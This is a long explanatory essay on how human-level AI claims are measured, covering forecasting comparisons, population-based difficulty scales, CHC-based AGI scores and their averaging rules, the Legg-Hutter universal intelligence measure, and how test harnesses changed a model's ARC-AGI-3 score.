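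Everyone who beat the bot was therefore one of the 54 active forecasters. On the same forecasts, the bot did better than 97% of everyone who entered, including those who answered only a few questions, but worse than the typical active forecaster. The second ranking is more relevant to an organisation choosing between the bot and a committed amateur.

Whether an AI counts as human-level can also depend on how researchers combine people's results. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT for about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. Eight teams with internet access had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, which was higher than the average team's score but lower than the score for all the teams combined, which counted a problem as solved if at least one team had solved it.

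That combined score shows what the group could do between them, but it gives people eight attempts at each problem. A comparable score for a model would count a problem as solved if any of eight separate runs solved it.

### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Metaculus has also compared teams of people with teams of bots since 2024. According to its report on the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters, recruited for their strong records, and a larger number of bots gave probabilities for the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the shared questions.

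Metaculus formed these teams afterwards by combining individual forecasts, so the members did not work together. For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities, which limits the effect of one wild guess. Ten people who could argue and divide up the research might do better or worse.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. The result gives no good reason to think that either team is better, but it doesn't prove them equal. In spring the professionals had led by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a bot lead of 2.37 to a human lead of 4.87.

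AI systems had improved a lot. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals led them by 20.03 points, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

Comparing individuals gives a less even picture. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026. In spring, nine of the ten had, even though the two teams were close. The spring results could therefore be used to claim that machines had caught up or to deny it, depending on whether teams or individuals were compared. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because ranking many individuals makes it more likely that at least one is misplaced by chance.

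The choice of machines also matters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The near-draw was between ten very good forecasters and ten very good bots, so it doesn't directly measure how the average member of either group performs.

Human baselines also become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models. It warned that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

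Collecting new human answers raises a different problem, because forecasters now use language models too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24–28%. A baseline from forecasters working as they normally do may therefore include some of the models' ability. Banning the tools would better isolate human ability, but the baseline would no longer show how well professionals do their jobs.

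### A scale set by the world population

Romero and colleagues want to make results from different tests comparable, regardless of who took them. They propose rating each question by the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. A machine's ability would then be a level on that scale, and a given level would be equally rare among people whether the test covered logic or geography.

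They began with five sources of human results, keeping only questions that need no pictures and marking every answer right or wrong.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, an international school test | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, another school test | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 in mathematics and science |
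| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Nearly 97,000 people in the original sample, mostly students and about 75% in the US, plus later samples | 25 on number and letter series and verbal reasoning |
| UK Biobank, a health study | 168,415 British adults, from a group aged 40 to 69 when recruited | 13 reasoning questions with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench, a test for language models | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 on subjects such as arithmetic, geography and science |

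A language model then rated each question from 0 to 5+ on how much it requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, following published descriptions of each level. A long but simple question might rate high on attention and low on reasoning.

None of the five groups represents humanity, so the researchers used a language model to estimate how people worldwide would do. They gave it each question, a description of the people who had taken the test and the share who had got it right. In one PISA question, students use the formula n/P = 140, where n is steps per minute and P is the length of a pace in metres, to work out the speed of a man whose pace is 0.80 metres. The answer is 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour, and 19% of the students got it right. The researchers asked the model what percentage of the whole world population would do so under similar exam conditions,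 allowing for age, health, access to education and what people forget after school.

The estimated share, p, gives the question's level, L:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the logarithm, and determines how much rarer success becomes with each step up the scale. With B = 10:

- if 10% of people succeed, L = −log₁₀(0.1) = 1
- if 1% succeed, L = −log₁₀(0.01) = 2
- if 0.1% succeed, L = −log₁₀(0.001) = 3

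The original scales used a base of 10 for every ability, which assumes that each step up in level makes success ten times rarer. To check this, Romero and colleagues took the questions on which a given ability was the main demand, or tied for it, and compared their rated levels with the levels implied by the estimated success rates. Success became about 17 times rarer with each step for attention, but only about 5 times rarer for knowledge. With those bases, about one person in 4,900 would correctly answer a level-3 question that tested attention, compared with one in 133 for a level-3 question that tested knowledge.

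The base came out at about 1 for comprehension and for spatial reasoning, which means people did roughly as well on questions rated difficult as on those rated easy. The formula cannot be used with a base of exactly 1. For understanding other minds, questions rated harder even appeared easier, which the researchers attributed to having too few examples at the higher levels.

They conclude that once the scales are comparable, current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in its other abilities. The adjustment to the bases makes a given level of knowledge less exceptional than the same level of attention, which on its own would lower AI's standing in knowledge. The models' knowledge must therefore be high enough on the rating scales to make up for that. The finding fits with how the models learn, since they are trained on far more text than any person could read.

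### Can a language model stand in for the missing people?

The scale depends on the extrapolated success rates. Romero and colleagues tested the method on cases where they knew the actual rate. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or students from one country, and asked them to predict the rate for everyone who took the test.

On ICAR, the language models' predictions had an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's own rate was used as the prediction. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was above 0.92 for every model.

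The method performed worse on TIMSS than on ICAR. The average error rose to between 12 and 16 points, and the correlation with the overall results fell to between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so by that measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. The researchers expect better models and more explicit calibration to close the gap, but TIMSS covers many countries and school systems, so it is closer than ICAR to the problem the method has to solve. Errors also grew with cultural distance.

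Estimating how the world population would perform is harder than either validation test. In those tests, each subgroup was part of the larger group whose results the model had to predict, and everyone in both groups had taken the exam. The world population includes infants, people with dementia and adults who never went to school, and nobody knows how they would have done on these questions. The language models' training data may also have included published results for such well-known exams, which would make the method look more accurate in validation than it is.

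Because the scale is logarithmic, the same error also matters more at the top. Suppose an estimate is three percentage points too high. If 50% of people can answer the question, its level changes only from 0.30 to 0.28. If 1% can, the estimate becomes 4% and the level falls from 2 to 1.4. An error of 12 points, the smallest average error on TIMSS, would turn that 1% into 13% and put the question below level 1. The average error may not apply to questions that so few people can answer, but neither validation test shows that the method is accurate for them, and claims about expert or superhuman ability depend on those questions.

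For now, the extrapolation is reasonable for ordinary reasoning questions and people fairly similar to those already tested. It isn't reliable enough to show that a machine has an ability found in one person in a thousand worldwide. The formula doesn't need a language model and would work just as well with results from a proper international sample.

The world population is also an odd target for machines. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including babies and people with cognitive decline may make "human level" easier to reach than if the reference were healthy, educated adults. They want to use the world population to set the units of the scale, much as the size of the Earth was once used to define the metre. Researchers could then place schoolchildren, surgeons and machines on the same scale without treating the average human as a target.

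### Whether "human" can be a standard at all

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no such work can make "human-level intelligence" a viable theoretical definition of AGI. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them or method for adding up their abilities, and no fixed allowance of time or equipment. Saying that a machine performs "at the level of a human" therefore doesn't specify a definite standard of comparison.

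Majumdar adds that even a perfect sample of humanity would not provide a standard of general intelligence, because people are not general problem-solvers. They are good at what their surroundings and culture have prepared them for, such as following hints in conversation, but fail at large sums that a cheap calculator can do. Majumdar calls the human comparison sociological rather than a definition of general intelligence.

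The first part of this argument is right about the phrase "human level" alone, but a claim can be more specific. Majumdar holds that sweeping claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of success and the resources allowed. A claim about human level must also specify the human population, and once it specifies all of these, it can be false. For example, the claim that Metaculus's ten best bots forecast as well as its ten professionals was clearly false in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026, the evidence no longer contradicted it.

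The second part is a problem only for those who treat human level as proof of unlimited generality. HLMI requires only breadth, and people's failures at some tasks don't make breadth impossible to test. But those failures mean that a machine could pass and still be unable to solve problems for which neither evolution nor schooling has prepared anyone.

Naming a population doesn't make it a good choice, though. A company could recruit untrained, badly paid volunteers, fully describe them, and truthfully report that its model had beaten them. Whether that matters depends on who is using the comparison. An employer thinking of replacing ten forecasters with forecasting bots needs to know how the bots compare with those ten, and learns very little from the fact that they beat most of humanity.

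## Which tasks are tested and how the scores are combined

Metaculus's best bots now forecast about as well as its professionals, but forecasting is a single skill. To claim that a machine matches people in general, researchers have to choose a set of tasks and a rule for combining the results. Both choices take judgement, and changing the rule can cut a model's score by more than half.

### Ten abilities from the psychology of intelligence

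In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at recalling digits also tend to be good at recalling words, both tests probably draw on the same ability.

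The theory has three layers. The top layer is a single general factor, the general intelligence that Gopnik rejects. The second layer consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning and short-term memory, and the third consists of more than 80 narrow ones. Nearly all the major IQ tests that psychologists give in person now follow this theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

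| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
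| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. GPT-5's scores across domains were very uneven, or "jagged", as AI researchers often say. It got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 points for everything else. Its weakest domain was long-term memory storage, where it got no points, followed by speed. Forrester described a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra.

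The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also uneven. At least 12 of those points came from tests with images or sound, which the version of GPT-4 in the comparison couldn't process. The scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not improve.

Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, so an ordinary graduate who has forgotten calculus would lose up to two points. Anyone can grade a model, but two graders may reach different totals because the definition specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for naming its reference group precisely, but points out that the definition doesn't say whether a system qualifies if it shows these abilities only when someone prompts it.

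Even the division into ten domains affects the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors and limbs. The longer list also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Psychologists have done both. If storage and retrieval were one domain, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61% with no change in its abilities.

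### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 80 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the sum divided by ten, is 72, the same as for a system that scores 72 in every domain. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0 for the first system and 72 for the second.

Neither result is obviously right. Under the arithmetic mean, excellent algebra can fully compensate for having no memory. A system missing one ability gets the same geometric mean as a system with no abilities, and small changes in scores near zero can change that mean enormously. If the uneven system scored 1 instead of 0 in its worst domain, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 52.

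Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one of these rules by averaging over a whole family of them, called generalised means. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

- p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean.
- As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean.
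- p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily still.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest single score.

Fourati's coherence score is the average height of this curve between p = −1 and p = 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati applied it to the first version of the domain scores.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
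|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 therefore drops from more than halfway to AGI to less than a quarter of the way, with exactly the same abilities.

GPT-5's coherence score of 24% depends on how the formula handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16 after replacing zeros with a tiny positive number to stop the formula from breaking down. The published figures fit a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth, the coherence score would be about 36%. Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no memory test could distinguish a millionth from a hundredth.

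Raising a single zero can also change the coherence score greatly. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%. That might be reasonable if a lack of lasting memory limits every other ability, but this is an assumption built into the formula, not a finding. The same improvement from zero in any other domain would raise the score equally, however useful or trivial the ability.

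As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of the way to AGI are different quantities, and the figures would not have matched if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

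The dispute about averages matters less for deciding whether a system is AGI than for judging how close it is. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, and no domain can exceed full marks, so each of these means reaches 100% only when every domain does. They warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

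How much a weakness should count also depends on whether a system can work around it. Models can make up for poor memory by keeping long documents in context, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long documents are an expensive substitute for memory and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The LessWrong essay *a bad definition of agi* asks why written step-by-step reasoning isn't also a contortion, since the model uses its skill with language to make up for weak logic. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a mode that sometimes reasons this way. The essay is right that they give no clear rule for telling an ability from a workaround. But they do give a practical reason to distrust some workarounds, and one can test it by checking whether a model still copes after several weeks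 on the same project.

### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026, doesn't calculate an overall score. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception, which covers sights, sounds and text
- generation, which covers speech, writing and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
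- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving in particular subjects
- social cognition

The last two faculties combine the other eight. The researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

This list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues, though both come from research on people. Speed is a tenth of the Hendrycks AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring it separately. Attention and metacognition are separate faculties in the DeepMind framework but not domains in the AGI score. Reading, where GPT-5 got full marks in the AGI score, is only one part of the DeepMind framework's perception faculty. A model could easily look more or less human-like depending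 on which list an evaluator picked.

The testing protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They vary the difficulty and format, keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on the answers, and have an outside party check the tasks and the results. The framework's representative sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Finally, evaluators calculate what percentage of the human sample the system beats in each faculty.

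Scoring each faculty separately produces ten percentiles instead of one number, so a weakness in one faculty is visible even if the system scores well in the others. A system above the human median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the best human score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

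If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but this standard still describes someone better-rounded than the typical adult in the sample.

A profile doesn't solve the averaging problem either, because each faculty contains many tasks. The framework's "memory" faculty includes general knowledge, memory of particular events and remembering to do something later. GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. An average of the two would look fairly ordinary, though the separate learning faculty might expose the gap. Burnell and colleagues suggest that statistical models that estimate ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers may work better than a simple average, but they don't settle on a method.

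The published profiles show only three hypothetical systems, so nobody can yet say how a real model does on this framework. Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce profiles of real models. They see large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many good tests are also public, so the answers may be in models' training data.

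The AGI score is also out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, still used those two models' scores. Epoch AI rates newer models on an index that combines many benchmarks, with GPT-4 at 126.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5. That is a large improvement, but the index doesn't measure percentages of human ability or show whether the newer model has closed the gap in memory.

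### Whether human categories fit machines

The CHC categories come from differences between people, which makes them an odd guide to the parts of a mind. If everyone could recognise objects equally well, object recognition would not appear as a separate factor, however much people relied on it. Machines differ from one another, and from people, in other ways, so their abilities may not group in the same way.

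Testers usually sample only a few tasks from each domain. A person who remembers a list of words will probably remember a short story as well, so a score on one test helps predict the score on the other. A machine may have been trained specifically for the word list, in which case its score may not predict how well it remembers the story. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter noted in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that a collection of programs for answering IQ questions could get a respectable IQ and be almost useless for anything else.

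*a bad definition of agi* argues that the test could even reject a real AGI. Its author imagines an AI made of four parts that are stupid separately but think like a person together, and objects that the test may require evaluators to switch some of them off. Hendrycks and colleagues don't insist on a single undivided system, though, which weakens the objection. They suggest that a model could gain long-term memory from an added module that keeps adjusting the model based on experience.

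Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human categories by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues make a more modest case, accepting that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines and that machines have abilities people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. They offer their list as a starting point and assess what a system can do rather than how it does it.

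One way to test the objection is to check whether AI models that do well on one test also do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 models like people taking a battery of tests. For the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies. At first sight, machines have a stronger general factor than people do.

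Much of the correlation between scores could be due to general progress. Later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, so scores on different tests rise together even if the skills are unrelated. Models also learn from overlapping data, and their makers aim at the same benchmarks. When Krakauer divided the models by period and used four benchmarks, the main factor's share fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among those from September 2024 on. A second factor seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall, but the last group contained only four models, far too few to establish a new structure.

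Krakauer's benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and factual or scientific questions, so they can't show whether machines have anything like the ten CHC domains. A strong common factor also wouldn't mean that any particular model is general. If every model lacked long-term memory, memory would contribute nothing to the differences between them, and the analysis would miss the problem. *Defining Intelligence* nevertheless proposes understanding AGI in terms of the shared variation in AI systems' performance. It concludes that the evidence so far points to "artificial achievement and expertise" more than to intelligence.

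The objection therefore matters more for some uses of these frameworks than for others. To support a claim that a machine matches people, evaluators need a good list of what people can do, and the list can be useful even if the machine works quite differently inside. The human categories are much less reliable for predicting how a machine will do on untried tasks, or for deciding which of its weaknesses limits its other abilities. Evaluators can't assume that a machine with a few good results in a domain will do well on the rest of it, as they often can with a person.

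### A measure with no human reference

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid human categories altogether. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or puzzle, which responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward.
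- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
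- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ is the resulting intelligence score.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next one. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well in the heavily weighted environments.

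Deep Blue would score very low. It would earn a high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in nearly all the others. A crude program that only tracked which actions had earned rewards in the past would score higher.

An agent's score under Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't depend on how anyone else performs, so it needs no human reference. The formula could also score people, but Legg and Hutter didn't know how well they would do. Much of the brain specialises in information from human senses, and that specialisation would be little help in an arbitrary computable environment. The formula therefore can't identify human level until somebody works out a person's score.

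Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find K, the length of the shortest description, for all of them. Proving that a description is the shortest would mean ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that samples programs at random from one simple reference computer and uses them as environments, though it covers only a finite sample.

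The formula also depends on the choice of reference computer, because a program that is short on one machine can be long on another. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference when comparing highly intelligent agents, but Leike and Hutter (2015) called the measure "entirely subjective" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They constructed weights that heavily favour an environment in which any departure from one arbitrary behaviour brings zero reward for ever. They proved that, with suitable weights, any computable strategy can score close to the maximum, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original weights, can score close to the minimum.

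Their examples are deliberately perverse, and a sensible choice of reference machine might avoid them. The 2011 test gave qualitatively similar results after minor changes to its reference machine, but it did not include a fundamentally different one. Even with a sensible machine, the weights favour simple environments so strongly that those with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). Almost all environments are more complex than that, probably including most of the work people care about.

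Legg and Hutter's formula depends on a choice of reference computer instead of psychologists' judgements about which abilities matter. Romero and colleagues' population scale has a related limit, because it puts different abilities in comparable units but doesn't determine how much each should count.

Legg and Hutter both contributed to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report. It uses the universal measure, though not literally, to explain what it would mean for machine intelligence to keep increasing beyond human level, but its standard for AGI itself is the median human on most cognitive tasks. The report also suggests that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current or future human interest. That would make the measure more relevant to human-level claims, but researchers would again have to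 decide which tasks to include.

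## How test conditions change the comparison

Two evaluators can use the same people, tasks and scoring rule and still get different results for the same machine if they run the test differently. Time, number of attempts, tools, memory, instructions, cost and prior exposure to the questions can each favour the people or the machine. Identical conditions can also be unfair. Banning calculators, for instance, handicaps most people more than a model that is good at arithmetic.

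### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, is a useful case because its makers tried to match the conditions and published much of what they did. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player must work them out by trial and error. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

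The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline, in actions, and a is the number of actions the machine took. In an example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the baseline for a level is 10 actions, so a machine that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A machine can score slightly above 100% on a level, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more, so a machine that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 67%.

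The baseline comes from members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, for up to 30 minutes. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could set the standard for everybody.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means playing every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it, which is much better than the average person does. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but a game qualifies if at least two people finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games succeeded, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled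 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% under the same rules.

A forum user, momom2, complained that the foundation had guaranteed a high human score by using only successful players to set the baseline. The complaint is fair if readers take "100%" to mean the ordinary human level. But the foundation's narrower claim, that untrained people can solve every game, is true.

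### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for Astra on the same 55 unpublished games. The tests differed only in the *harness*, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated turns during a test. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move but lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning and to summarise the history when it gets long.

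| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

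TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. Its researchers found that the model had to work out each game afresh after every move and lost its oldest moves once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up, without special settings for any provider, to keep comparisons fair.

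Both sides have a point, because they are making different comparisons. The human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next and would have done much worse if they had forgotten it each time, so 99.9% is the fairer score for comparing Astra with people. The conditions still weren't identical, because the testers had no notepad and the adapter stores the model's reasoning more reliably than a person could remember it.

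The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, though its shared interface can still suit one model more than another. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of 70.3% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the higher best score, at 100% compared with 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

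Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW admits that it was among the outlets that set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement in a few months.

Even Astra's lower score may be above the ordinary human level. It exceeds OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester, although that estimate comes from the public games and Astra was scored on the unpublished ones. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says Astra has now passed human parity on this measure. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

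ARC Prize nevertheless repeated its warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small part of that ability because their rules are fixed and each level has a definite end, while people also learn skills when the rules change and nobody has decided what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2026* reports that the foundation plans a successor for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

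### Time, tools, instructions and money

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. The human testers had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned $5 for each game they finished. That gave them a reason to click quickly and see what happened instead of saving moves, which may have raised the human action counts and made Astra look more efficient.

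Giving a person and a model the same time limit favors the model, because it can produce text much faster. Both could instead work until they stop improving, but people get tired, and running a model for that long can be expensive. For a practical job, the natural limit is the job's actual deadline, but for a claim about intelligence in general, there is no obvious way to decide how much computing time should count as equal to a minute of human thought.

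The choice is similar with tools. Evaluators can ban them for both sides or allow each side its usual ones, and the two rules test different things. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a sandbox where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a program that predicted the guards' patrols. The human testers had no comparable tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together. Its official tests don't give models tools, but evaluators can't completely enforce a ban. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company's model might use its own tools behind the interface, where outsiders can't see them.

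People and models got the same brief instructions. The prompt for models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." But people saw the grid as a coloured picture, while models received it as text, with a number for each of its 4,096 cells. A person would find the games almost impossible to play from those numbers, and a model might do worse with only the picture than with the text. It may be fairest to give each side the format it handles best, but testers would first have to find out which format that is.

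A machine's score can also reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote its extra instructions. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing a few of the public games. On a variant of one game, it raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that harnesses built for particular games provide little evidence of progress towards AGI. This is a good argument against hand-written strategies, but not against the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games and uses features available to any developer.

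Costs are easier to measure, but no easier to compare on equal terms. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, more than 25 times as much. These prices are the right comparison for someone deciding whether to pay a person or the model to play the games. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain power would cost 0.067 cents per game. Comparing that figure with Astra's cost exaggerates the gap, because the model's retail price also has to cover chips and staff. A fair comparison of energy would need the model's electricity use, which ARC Prize doesn't give.

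### One success, or success every time

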